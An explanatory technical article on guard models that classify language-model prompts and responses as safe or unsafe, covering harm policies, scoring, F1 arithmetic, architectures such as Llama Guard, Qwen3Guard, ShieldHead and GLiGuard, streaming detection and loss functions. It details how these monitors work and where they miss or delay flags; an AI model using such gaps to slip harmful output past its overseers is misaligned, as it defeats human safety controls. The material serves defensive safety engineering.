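# Guard models for language models: binary and graded safety labels, and training against expert judgement

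## What does a guard model decide?

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether text going into or coming out of a language model is safe. It runs alongside the main model, which answers questions and carries out tasks. The surrounding software uses the guard model's verdict to pass the text on, block it or send it to a person. Developers also call guard models guardrail models or safeguards. Most are fairly small language models that a developer has trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text.

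Developers also train main models to refuse harmful requests. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe guard models as a supplement to that training, because an operator can add one without altering the main model. Their report, *ExpGuard*, covers a guard for finance, medicine and law.

A guard can run before or after the main model, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the advantages of each position. A guard placed before the main model can stop a bad request early, which saves the computation needed to generate an answer. A guard placed after it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent request, though the software may have to hold the answer back while the guard runs. Some products check only the prompt or only the response, and some guards judge both in a single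 call.

### Prompts and responses

Judging what the user asked is *prompt classification*. Judging what the model answered, in the light of what the user asked, is *response classification*.

A user might ask a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, and under most policies a guard should pass the question. The main model might then refuse to answer, name the common products that release toxic gas together and tell the user to keep them apart, or detail the amounts and conditions that produce the most gas. The prompt verdict is the same in all three cases, but a response classifier has reason to flag only the detailed answer. If the user instead asks how to make a neighbour ill with cleaning products, the prompt is unsafe, but a refusal is still a safe response.

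*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's first guard model, argued that classifying prompts and classifying responses are separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and help, while chatbots mostly provide them. For example, a user might ask a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and a chatbot might give the unsafe answer of stealing one from a zoo. For the training data, Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) labelled 13,997 prompts, each with a response written by another Meta model. They marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as unsafe, so at least 678 pairs must have combined a safe prompt with an unsafe response. The responses were a deliberate mix of cooperation and refusal, so this figure doesn't show how often a deployed chatbot gives unsafe responses.

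The test for harm can also differ between prompts and responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guards from the Chinese developer Qwen, counts a prompt as potentially harmful if it raises a harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer. The test for responses is whether they give harmful information or advice. The prompt test is broader, and a literal reading of it might catch even the innocent question about cleaners. Qwen also has one category only for prompts, called jailbreak, which covers attempts to override the main model's instructions.

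A response classifier needs the prompt as well as the response. "Yes, that's fine" is a harmless answer to most questions, but a dangerous one if the user asked whether they can mix bleach and ammonia.

Neither task measures whether the main model was helpful. In the cleaners example, the refusal and the warning are both safe, but the refusal doesn't help the user. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) made the same point in *WildGuard* with a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. If a model mistakes this for a request about violence and refuses, its response is harmless but unhelpful. They therefore trained their guard to make a third judgement, whether the response is a refusal.

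The WildGuard paper also tested whether a harm verdict alone can identify refusals, by counting every safe response as a refusal and every harmful one as compliance. On the paper's test set, Llama Guard 2, Meta's second version, had an F1 score (explained below) of 90.8 out of 100 for detecting harmful responses, but only 64.1 for detecting refusals this way. On harmful prompts alone, the refusal score rose to 85.0, as expected, since a safe reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. WildGuard, which judges refusals separately, scored 94.7 on harm and 92.8 on refusals.

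### Policies and harm categories

A guard model judges text against a *safety policy*, the written rules for what counts as unsafe. Inan and colleagues divide a policy into a list of kinds of harm, or *harm categories*, and guidelines that draw the line between safe and unsafe text in each category. Llama Guard began with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

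The guidelines matter as much as the category names. For example, even a kind and supportive reply to someone who talks of harming themselves breaks Llama Guard's self-harm rule unless it points to appropriate health resources.

The detailed answer about cleaners is a harder case under the same policy. The weapons category covers instructions for making chemical weapons, but someone mixing household cleaners is not obviously making one, and no category covers household accidents. Qwen's self-harm category fits the answer much better, because it includes text that details methods for dangerous activities that could cause serious injury. So two guards could label this answer differently, and each label could be correct under that guard's policy.

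Policies have since grown more detailed. The default policy in *SingGuard* (2026) has 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk. But even a detailed policy doesn't suit every operator. *Shieldstral* (2026), on a guard from the French company Mistral, gives the example of content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but could do harm on a mental health platform.

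*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 (block) or 0 (pass). The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output the main model can produce, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that blocks nothing is permissive. Under this definition, an output is forbidden or permitted regardless of the prompt. Working policies often cannot make that simplification, because whether a reply like "Yes, that's fine" is acceptable depends on what the user asked.

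### From moderation classifiers to Llama Guard

Guard models descend from the tools that websites use to moderate comments and posts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. The classifier was a small GPT model whose final layer had been replaced with eight separate outputs. Five corresponded to broad categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three to especially severe subcategories, such as sexual content involving minors. Because the categories were part of the network itself, an operator could not change the policy by giving the model new instructions.

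Inan and colleagues raised that objection against the moderation services of the time, along with three others: the services did not distinguish the user's text from the chatbot's, outsiders could not train them further, and the underlying models were small. They instead used Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and treated moderation as an instruction-following task. The instruction contains the harm categories with a description of each, whether to judge the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. An operator can change the policy by editing the instruction.

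To make the model attend to the list of categories in its instruction, the team sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training example and changed the correct answer to "safe". The same conversation could therefore be labelled unsafe under one list and safe under a shorter one.

Llama Guard and OpenAI's classifier each did better on the test that used its own developer's policy. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's classifier 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard had OpenAI's categories written into its instruction but no training on OpenAI's examples, and it scored 0.847, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's classifier.

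By 2026 the successors included Qwen3Guard, which adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and Shieldstral, which takes the operator's rule as a plain yes-or-no question. Others, such as the guard in *AdaGuard* (2026), also judge the actions that AI agents take through software tools.

### Labels, grades and scores

A guard's verdict can take three forms. A *binary label* has two values, safe and unsafe. A *graded label* has three or more values, ordered from safe to most unsafe. A *score* is a number between 0 and 1 that the guard assigns to "unsafe". A guard built on a language model computes this score from the probabilities of its possible answers. For the detailed answer about cleaners, the three verdicts might be "unsafe", "level 2 of 3" and "0.85".

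A severity level measures how harmful the content is, while a score reflects how confident the guard is that the content breaks the policy at all. They look alike because both are numbers that go up as things get worse. If a policy bans insults and a comment calls someone an idiot, the harm is slight but the violation is certain, so the severity is low and the score should be close to 1. The detailed answer about cleaners could easily have a high severity and a lower score. Toxic gas can injure people badly, but if the policy is vague about household products, the guard might reasonably give a score of 0.5. That would mean the guard is unsure whether the answer breaks the policy, not that the answer is moderately harmful.

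Harm category is separate from both. Self-harm and harassment are kinds of harm, and each can be mild or grave.

Commercial moderation services already returned different kinds of output in 2023. OpenAI's service and Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, returned a probability for each category. Microsoft's Azure service returned a whole number from 0 to 6, with 6 for the most severe violations. Azure's scale did not specify where "unsafe" begins, so Inan and colleagues had to choose a cut-off to compare its scores with binary labels. They tried every value from 1 to 6 and kept the one that worked best on each dataset.

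Designers have also mixed severity into the categories. Markov and colleagues ranked content by severity within their categories. Under hateful content, for instance, a call for violence ranks above a derogatory stereotype, and a neutral mention of a group ranks below both and is acceptable. They argued that such subdivisions capture a difference in consequences and reduce disagreement among labellers. But their classifier had one yes-or-no category for hateful content and another for hateful content with threats or calls for violence, rather than an output for rank. By contrast, *Shieldstral* required the categories in its test of unfamiliar policies to differ by type of harm and never by severity. Qwen keeps categories and levels in separate lists, and its guard reports both.

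### Counting the errors

Most published comparisons reduce a guard's verdict to safe or unsafe, whatever its original form, and count the mistakes. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 items, 100 of them unsafe, and a guard flags 100 items as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe items | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, also 80 of 100, or 0.80. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe items that the guard flags, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%. Some comparisons give its complement, specificity, which is 97.8% here.

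*F1* combines precision and recall in one number by taking their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.80. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A guard with perfect precision that caught only a tenth of the unsafe items would have an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.55. Accuracy is much less useful. The guard in the table is right 96% of the time, but a guard that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time.

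F1 depends on how much of the test set is unsafe, a weakness that is easy to miss in tables of results. Even if the guard's recall stays at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 2.2%, its F1 changes with the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Artificial Analysis used two test sets with very different mixes. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, the guard's F1 would be about 0.88. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of which are toxic, it would be about 0.76. In OpenAI's own traffic, Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of randomly chosen samples received any undesired label. At that rate, the F1 would fall to about 0.66, and more than two in five flags would be false alarms. Real scores will not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the difficulty of the items changes as well. Still, an F1 from a balanced test set probably overstates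 how well a guard will perform on mostly harmless text.

F1 also gives every miss the same weight. If the 20 unsafe items that the guard missed include a rude remark and the detailed answer about cleaners, both lower recall by the same amount.

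## How does a language model produce a safety label?

Language models continue text. A developer can get a safety verdict from one by phrasing the question so that the next word is the answer, or by taking the answer from the model's internal computation. The choice affects how long a verdict takes, from under a millisecond to several seconds, and whether it comes with a usable score.

The model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's *hidden state*. In most language models, the hidden state depends on that token and everything before it. A final layer uses the last token's hidden state to compute a number, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To write text, the software picks a token according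 to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Each run is a *forward pass*. The model can process a whole prompt in one pass, but an answer of ten tokens takes ten passes, one after another.

### Writing the verdict as text

Llama Guard generates its verdict as text, followed by the codes of any violated categories. WildGuard and the generative version of Qwen3Guard also generate text but give more answers. When this version of Qwen3Guard classifies a response, it gives a safety level, a harm category and a line stating whether the response is a refusal, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

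The order of the answers matters because each token depends on the ones before it, so an error in the first word tends to carry over to the rest. A guard that has already written "safe" is unlikely to name a category afterwards, even if it would have named self-harm had the category come first.

An operator can get a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its verdict. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20, and all other tokens together 0.20. The operator can use 0.60 as the score, or ignore the other tokens and rescale, which gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Both are reasonable, but a threshold chosen for one will not suit the other. A hosted service that returns only the written verdict provides no score.

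*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard from the company Astroware AI that classifies only prompts and comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The guard picks the most probable of 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a policy category, and can write further labels if a prompt involves several kinds of harm. Software then reduces the result to safe or unsafe. The guard's confidence in a category comes from the probability of generating that label. An operator could use it to automatically block prompts labelled as cyber abuse with high confidence, and to send prompts labelled as regulated advice with low confidence to a person.

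When a guard model has several unsafe labels, choosing the most probable label and then reducing it to "safe" or "unsafe" can give a different verdict from adding up the probabilities of the unsafe labels first. Suppose the model gives a prompt about a toxin a probability of 0.4 for "safe", 0.3 for "unsafe, chemical weapons" and 0.3 for "unsafe, biological weapons". "Safe" is the most probable single label, but the unsafe labels have a combined probability of 0.6. An operator who wants a score for "unsafe" should use that sum rather than the probability of the top label.

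In the developers' own comparison, the smaller HaloGuard had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven sets of test prompts, higher than any other open guard they tried, including one with 27 billion parameters. A guard that writes its verdict as text does not have to be large, but generating the text takes most of its running time.

### Comparing two answer tokens

ShieldGemma, a family of guards that Google released in 2024, writes as little as possible. Its answer is a single token, "Yes" or "No", and the software can compare the logits of the two. If the logits are *y* and *n*, the score is

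exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)),

which depends only on the difference between them. Equal logits give 0.5. If "Yes" leads by 1.73, the score is 0.85, and if it leads by 4, the score is 0.98.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) measured how much time this saves. They timed four guards on one NVIDIA A100 chip, giving each guard one text at a time. The table shows the median time in milliseconds for inputs of three lengths.

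| Guard | Parameters | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 426 | 428 | 486 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421 | 428 | 454 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85 | 138 | 314 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 | 32 | 73 |

Both Qwen3Guard models take nearly as long for 64 input tokens as for 1,024, so almost all of their time must go into writing the answer. ShieldGemma's time nearly quadruples over the same range, because most of its work is processing the input. Even so, ShieldGemma with 27 billion parameters is faster than Qwen3Guard with 4 billion at every input length.

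The exact ratios may be unreliable. Zaratiana and colleagues ran the three larger guards with a general-purpose library, and software designed for serving language models would probably narrow the gap to their own model. The figures for the smaller Qwen3Guard also look wrong. It processed about 2.3 texts per second whether it received them one at a time or 16 at once, while the larger Qwen3Guard went from 2.5 to 19. This is more likely due to a problem with the setup than to a property of the smaller model.

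An operator could apply the same shortcut to Llama Guard by stopping it after the verdict, but would lose the category codes. The main drawback of a one-token answer is that a "Yes" doesn't identify which part of the policy the text breaks, so an operator who wants to know has to ask about each category separately.

### Adding a classification head

A language model's final layer computes a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, but a guard needs only two or three labels. A developer can therefore attach a small network, called a *classification head*, that computes one probability per label from the hidden state. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier worked this way. Because the head outputs only label probabilities, the developer can use them directly as scores and has no text to parse.

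Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *ShieldHead* to do without a separate guard model. They attached the head to the chat model, which already computes hidden states to write its response. The head gives a probability of safe and unsafe at every token. Its output at the last token of the prompt is the verdict on the prompt, and its output at the last token of the response is the verdict on the response. In their measurements, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 48 milliseconds to generate one token, and the head added 0.4 milliseconds.

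The head can take context into account because the hidden state reflects it. In one of the paper's examples, the word "steal" appears in both the user's request and the chatbot's answer. The head marks it as risky in the request but not in the answer, where it follows the words "not permissible to".

Xuan and colleagues attached the head to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and got an average F1 of 79.3 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on two sets of responses. WildGuard, whose training data they also used, scored 78.0 and 84.1. So a small head can match a full guard model on these tests, but the result depends on the chat model it is attached to. With Llama 3.1, the response average fell to 79.7, almost entirely because of a drop of nearly 12 points on one of the two test sets.

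The design also requires access to the chat model's hidden states, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Each new chat model needs a new head, although training one for Llama 3.1 took less than an hour on four chips.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, keeps the guard separate from the main model. NSFA stands for "not secure for agents", and the guard looks for threats such as prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to hijack an AI agent. Its developers trained classification heads on top of the guard while keeping the guard's other weights fixed. They can therefore train another head to cover a new risk without changing the results of the existing heads.

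All the heads share one forward pass, so extra heads add very little time. The guard takes 45 to 57 milliseconds to produce a verdict, and going from 5 heads to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds. The Ant Group team also trained heads for agent threats on a frozen Llama Guard 3, which then outperformed every other outside guard on the team's three test sets. Llama Guard's hidden states seem to contain a good deal of information about risks that its written verdicts don't cover.

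However, the accuracy and speed that *SingGuard-NSFA* reports come from different modes. All four sizes of the guard reach an F1 of at least 94 on tests the developers built, using a slower mode in which the model writes out its reasoning. The time of about 50 milliseconds applies to the heads.

### A verdict at every token

Chatbots usually display text as they write it. If a guard waits for the complete response, the user may have read the harmful part before the guard labels it. Stream Qwen3Guard, the second variant in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, avoids this by labelling the response after every token.

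Stream Qwen3Guard is a separate model with two heads on its last layer, one for prompts and one for responses. The software sends the user's prompt to the guard and to the main model at the same time. The prompt head gives a verdict at the end of the prompt, and the software then continues or stops. If it continues, the guard's response head classifies each token as the main model writes it.

Each head first multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix of learned weights and normalizes the result. From this it computes one set of probabilities for the three safety levels and another for the harm categories. For the response head, with *W* standing for a matrix of weights:

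```
x_r      = LayerNorm(W_r-pre · h)
y_r-risk = Softmax(W_r-risk · x_r)
y_r-cat  = Softmax(W_r-cat · x_r)
```

The prompt head has the same form with its own weights. In the Qwen report, the last line instead repeats the prompt head's category formula. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the report lists W_r-cat among the learned weights but never uses it in a formula.

The streaming guard keeps its computations for earlier tokens, so each new verdict takes little computation. The Qwen team compared it with the generative version, for which they simulated streaming by resubmitting the whole response after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token response, the generative version processes 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 320, for a total of 1,760, while the streaming version processes 320. The streaming version's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, and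 the generative version's grew much faster. Resubmission is an inefficient baseline, though, and a setup that reused earlier computations could do better.

#### Where the token labels come from

The Qwen team needed a label for every token to train the response head, but it had labels only for whole responses. So for each response labelled unsafe or controversial, the team had to find the token where the unsafe or controversial content begins.

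The team cut the response off after each token in turn and had several language models write continuations. The generative Qwen3Guard then judged each completed response. If it judged at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments. This step takes a lot of computation, since with ten continuations for each position, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations.

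Continuations alone can place the start of unsafe content too early. Suppose a user asks how to get the most toxic gas from household cleaners, and the response begins with "Sure." Most continuations might well be dangerous, but the word itself contains nothing harmful. So the team added a second check, in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged only the text up to that point and was instructed not to guess what would follow. It should label "Sure." as safe and flag the response only once the amounts and conditions appear.

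The first token that fails both checks marks the boundary. Every token before it gets the label "safe", and every token from there on gets the label of the whole response, including harmless words such as "the". The head therefore learns to detect whether the response has become unsafe by a given token, which an operator needs to know to stop it. But the labels depend on two other Qwen models, so any consistent mistake they share will end up in the training data.

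Xuan and colleagues had the same problem with ShieldHead and found a solution that used fewer resources. They first gave each token the label of its whole sentence. During training, they kept running averages of the typical hidden states for safe and unsafe tokens, and gradually moved each token's label towards the class it resembled more. The label of a neutral word in an unsafe sentence could then move towards "safe".

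The evidence that ShieldHead works at the level of tokens is weak. It scored an F1 of 84.7 on 30 conversations with 2,694 hand-labelled tokens. But 1,745 of those tokens were unsafe, so a classifier that labelled every token unsafe would have scored 78.6.

#### Two flags in a row

A guard that gives hundreds of verdicts on each response has many chances to raise a false alarm. Stream Qwen3Guard therefore flags a response only when it labels two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. It then gives the response the second token's category.

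Suppose the head wrongly flags 1% of safe tokens, at random. A safe response of 300 tokens would have about a 95% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 3% chance of two in a row. Real errors probably cluster around particular phrases, which would make the rule of requiring two flags in a row less effective than this. The rule also delays detection by one token.

#### How early and how accurately it detects harm

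To test how promptly the guard reacts, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used 813 responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. Even in those cases, a user could have seen harmful text before the flag, because it could come at the end of the sentence. The team had also removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining ones were probably easier than average.

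The guard did worse on 569 samples that included a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these samples, and was late or missed it in the rest. This figure is not directly comparable with the 86.0%, which requires the guard to identify the right sentence. The report attributes the difficulty to the informal and unstructured style of such reasoning.

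Streaming also reduces accuracy, by around two points of F1 on average compared with the generative version, according to the Qwen team. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the English average fell from 89.3 to 89.1 on prompts and from 83.7 to 81.8 on responses. A larger loss on responses makes sense, because the guard has to judge them before they are finished, while it always has the complete prompt. But the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) fell from 74.8 to 64.4 on prompts in many languages. Incomplete text can't explain that drop, so an operator who wants to use the smallest model for languages other than English should test it first.

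### Scoring labels with an encoder

The guards described so far process text from left to right, as a model must to generate text. An *encoder* is a language model that computes each token's hidden state from the whole text, including the tokens after it. It cannot hold a conversation, but classification doesn't require that. GLiGuard is a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that Zaratiana and colleagues adapted for moderation.

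The model's input lists tasks, such as judging the safety of a prompt, and the possible labels for each, followed by the text to be judged. A marker token precedes each label. Every position can use information from every other, so the hidden state at a marker reflects its own label, the competing labels and the text. A small network turns each marker's hidden state into a logit for its label.

How the guard turns logits into labels depends on the task. If exactly one label can be right, as with safe and unsafe, a softmax converts the logits into probabilities and the guard chooses the most probable label. If several can be right at once, as with the 14 harm categories, the guard converts each logit into a separate probability between 0 and 1. It keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.5, or the single most probable label if none reaches 0.5.

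GLiGuard handles all the tasks in one forward pass, so it needs only 26 milliseconds for a short text. The operator can choose the tasks by editing the input. Zaratiana and colleagues claim this flexibility only for tasks and labels on which they trained the model, and leave unfamiliar labels to future work.

#### Combining several predictions

GLiGuard makes several predictions about the same text, and they can contradict each other. It might give the detailed answer about household cleaners the label "safe" and the category "self-harm". Zaratiana and colleagues wrote fixed rules for such cases:

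- If the guard predicts any harm category other than "benign", the text is unsafe, whatever the safety prediction.
- If it predicts any jailbreak strategy in a prompt, the prompt is unsafe.
- If it predicts that a response is a refusal, the response is safe.

The rules about harm categories and jailbreaks can only add flags, so they can catch more unsafe text but also raise more false alarms. The refusal rule can only remove flags, which can reduce false alarms but lets a harmful answer through if the guard mistakes it for a refusal.

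The team tested whether the added flags improved the safety labels. On five sets of prompts, the safety prediction alone had an average F1 of 87.0. Adding the rule about harm categories raised the average to 87.7, and adding the jailbreak rule as well lowered it to 87.3. The harm rule had larger effects on some individual sets. It raised F1 by 3.2 points on HarmBench, which consists of adversarial requests, but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation data, which contains many borderline texts. On responses, the harm rule did not change the average F1. The team used the harm rule without the jailbreak rule for its main results.

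These rules also make the score harder to use. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 but "violence" a probability of 0.55, the verdict is unsafe, although the safety score is well below one half. To make the guard stricter or more lenient, an operator would have to adjust several thresholds together.

Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard comes within 1.7 points of the best guard on prompts and within 1.4 points on responses, even though the guards in the comparison are at least 23 times its size. The prompt result looks solid, but the response result is doubtful. The rival guards' scores are identical to those in the Qwen report, so the team probably copied them rather than rerunning the guards. That is risky because papers report very different scores on SafeRLHF, one of the four response test sets. WildGuard has an F1 of 64.2 on it in the Qwen report but 84.0 in the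 ShieldHead paper, which suggests that the papers used different versions of the data. GLiGuard scores 84.5 on it, far above its closest rival's 70.5. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 82.1 on responses, 6.5 points below the largest Qwen3Guard's 88.6.

Much of this gap comes from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain alarming words. GLiGuard scores 74.3 on it and WildGuard scores 94.7. The team's review of errors on prompts found the same weakness. For example, GLiGuard flagged "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as a crime.

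### Reasoning before the label

Some guards take longer to produce a label because they also write an analysis of the text. GuardReasoner (2025) writes out a chain of reasoning and then gives its label. ThinkGuard (2025) writes a critique along with the label. Both take the same input as Llama Guard, but their labels depend on the analysis as well as on the text.

Writing an analysis before choosing a label should help most where single words are misleading. With the remark about burning something down, for example, the model could first consider what the speaker means. Human reviewers can also check the analysis, although a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the model chose the label for that reason.

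Writing an analysis before the label slows the model down. Xuan and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, and at that speed an analysis of 200 tokens would take almost 10 seconds. Faster software and hardware would reduce this, but the analysis would still take many times as long as a one-word verdict. The operator can read a score from the probabilities of the final label, as with Llama Guard, but that score depends on the analysis the model wrote. A second run on the same text could produce a different analysis and score.

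*SingGuard-NSFA* offers both options in one guard. The classification heads check live traffic, and the written reasoning is for later audits, when no user is waiting for an answer.

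## How does cross-entropy training fit a guard model to its labels?

Training adjusts a guard model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make its scores match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. A *loss function* measures the disagreement between score and label on each example. The training software computes the average loss on a small batch of examples, works out how each weight affects it, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this thousands of times.

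Guards are usually trained with *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This formula explains much of how guards behave, including why adding safe examples to the training data makes a guard more lenient.

### From likelihood to loss

Suppose a guard gives the detailed answer about household cleaners a score *s*, its probability for "unsafe". Let the label *y* be 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The guard then gave the correct label a probability of *s* if *y* is 1, and of 1 − *s* if *y* is 0. One expression covers both cases:

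```
s^y · (1 − s)^(1 − y)
```

Multiplying these probabilities over the whole training set gives the probability of all the labels together, which statisticians call the *likelihood*. The best weights by this standard are the ones that make the likelihood as large as possible. A product of a million such numbers is too small for a computer to handle, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best weights unchanged. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimize. For one example, it is

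```
loss = −[ y · log s + (1 − y) · log(1 − s) ]
```

where log is the natural logarithm. This is binary cross-entropy.

Suppose a guard answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text is unsafe, with logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Their difference, *z* = 1.5, gives a score of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the label is "yes" and 1.70 if it is "no".

The training software also needs the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as *z* changes. The score rises with *z* at the rate *s*(1 − *s*), so the chain rule gives

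```
d loss / dz = [ −y/s + (1 − y)/(1 − s) ] · s(1 − s) = s − y
```

The gradient is the score minus the label. In the example, it is −0.18 if the label is "yes" and 0.82 if the label is "no". Training moves *z* against the gradient, so a "yes" label raises *z* and a "no" label lowers it more than four times as much. The gradient never reaches zero for a label of 0 or 1, so training still raises a score of 0.99 slightly when the text is unsafe and correctly labelled.

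With several labels, the loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct one. The gradient for each label's logit is the probability the model gave that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. Suppose a guard with Qwen's three labels gives a text 0.2 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 0.3 for unsafe, and the correct label is controversial. The loss is 0.69, and the gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. Training raises the logit for controversial and lowers the other two, with a stronger push on unsafe than on safe because the guard gave unsafe a higher probability.

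### Which outputs count towards the loss

According to *Shieldstral*, Mistral trained its guard with cross-entropy over the model's whole vocabulary at the position of the answer, although the guard's score compares only "yes" and "no". The loss for a "yes" label then splits into two parts:

```
−log P(yes) = −log P(yes or no) − log s
```

If the label is "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20 combined, the total loss is 0.51. Of this, 0.22 comes from the probability given to other tokens and 0.29 from the score of 0.75, which is the share of "yes" in the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A model quickly learns to put almost all its probability on the two permitted answers, and from then on the loss is nearly equal to binary cross-entropy.

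Guards that write more than one token have a loss at each token, and training software usually averages these losses. If the output is five tokens long and one of them is the verdict, the verdict has a fifth of the weight in the average. If the guard writes a 200-token analysis before a one-token verdict, the verdict has about 0.5% of the weight. A wrong verdict with a loss of 1.70 then adds less than 0.01 to the average, and the guard is trained mostly to reproduce the wording of the analysis. Learning the analysis is still useful, since the verdict depends on it, but a developer who cares mainly about the verdict has reason to give that token extra weight.

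Another solution is to keep the written output short. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for images, requests about images and responses to those requests. The guard writes a safety level and a harm category, without an explanation. For requests and responses, it also writes its predictions of what three other guards would decide. They then froze the model and trained small heads on top of it, each with its own loss.

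Stream Qwen3Guard, which labels a response after every token, has no written output at all. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its losses for a prompt (here *L_q*) and for a response of *T* tokens (*L_r*) as

```
L_q = L_q-risk + L_q-cat
L_r = (1/T) · Σ_t [ L_r-risk(t) + L_r-cat(t) ]
```

Each term is a cross-entropy, with "risk" for the safety level and "cat" for the harm category. The prompt loss applies only at the token that ends the prompt. The response loss applies at every token, and dividing by *T* gives long and short responses the same total weight. As a result, harm that starts late in a response has little influence on the loss. If the unsafe content begins at token 271 of 300, a head that labelled every token safe would be right on 90% of them.

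The category loss applies only where the correct level is unsafe or controversial. In that 300-token response, the category head trains on only the last 30 tokens. It is never trained on safe text, so its output is meaningful only where the risk head has flagged something. Wang and colleagues avoided this gap by including "none" among their categories.

Training a guard's outputs on the sum of their losses doesn't force the outputs to agree. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that the Singapore government uses. It has one head for safe or unsafe and six for harm categories, all trained together with equally weighted binary cross-entropy. On five test sets with about 43,000 texts in total, the safe-or-unsafe head flagged 4.2% of texts that no category head flagged, and passed 0.7% that at least one category head flagged. The team still kept the safe-or-unsafe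 head because it improved F1.

### Extra weight for difficult examples

Ordinary cross-entropy already has a larger gradient on examples the model gets wrong. *Focal loss* strengthens this by multiplying the cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability of the correct label and γ is a number the developer chooses. The factor is close to 0 for examples the model confidently gets right and close to 1 for those it confidently gets wrong.

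Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, added focal loss to cross-entropy instead of replacing it. Their guard is an encoder that labels the prompt as safe or unsafe and also labels each word, to show which words explain the verdict. Its loss for the prompt is

```
L = [ 1 + δ · (1 − p)^γ ] · cross-entropy
```

The loss for each word has the same form. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how one-sided a word's labels are in the training data. Suppose "kill" is labelled unsafe 90 times and safe 10 times. In "How to kill someone?", the word has its usual unsafe label, so δ is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. In "How to kill a computer process?", it has the less common safe label, so δ is 0 and only the cross-entropy remains. For prompts, δ combines the counts of the words whose labels match the prompt's.

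If γ is 2, for example, a guard that gave "unsafe" a probability of only 0.30 for "kill" in the murder question would have its loss multiplied by 1.39. At a probability of 0.95, the multiplier would be 1.002. The extra term therefore raises the loss noticeably only when the model gives the correct label a low probability and that label is the word's usual one.

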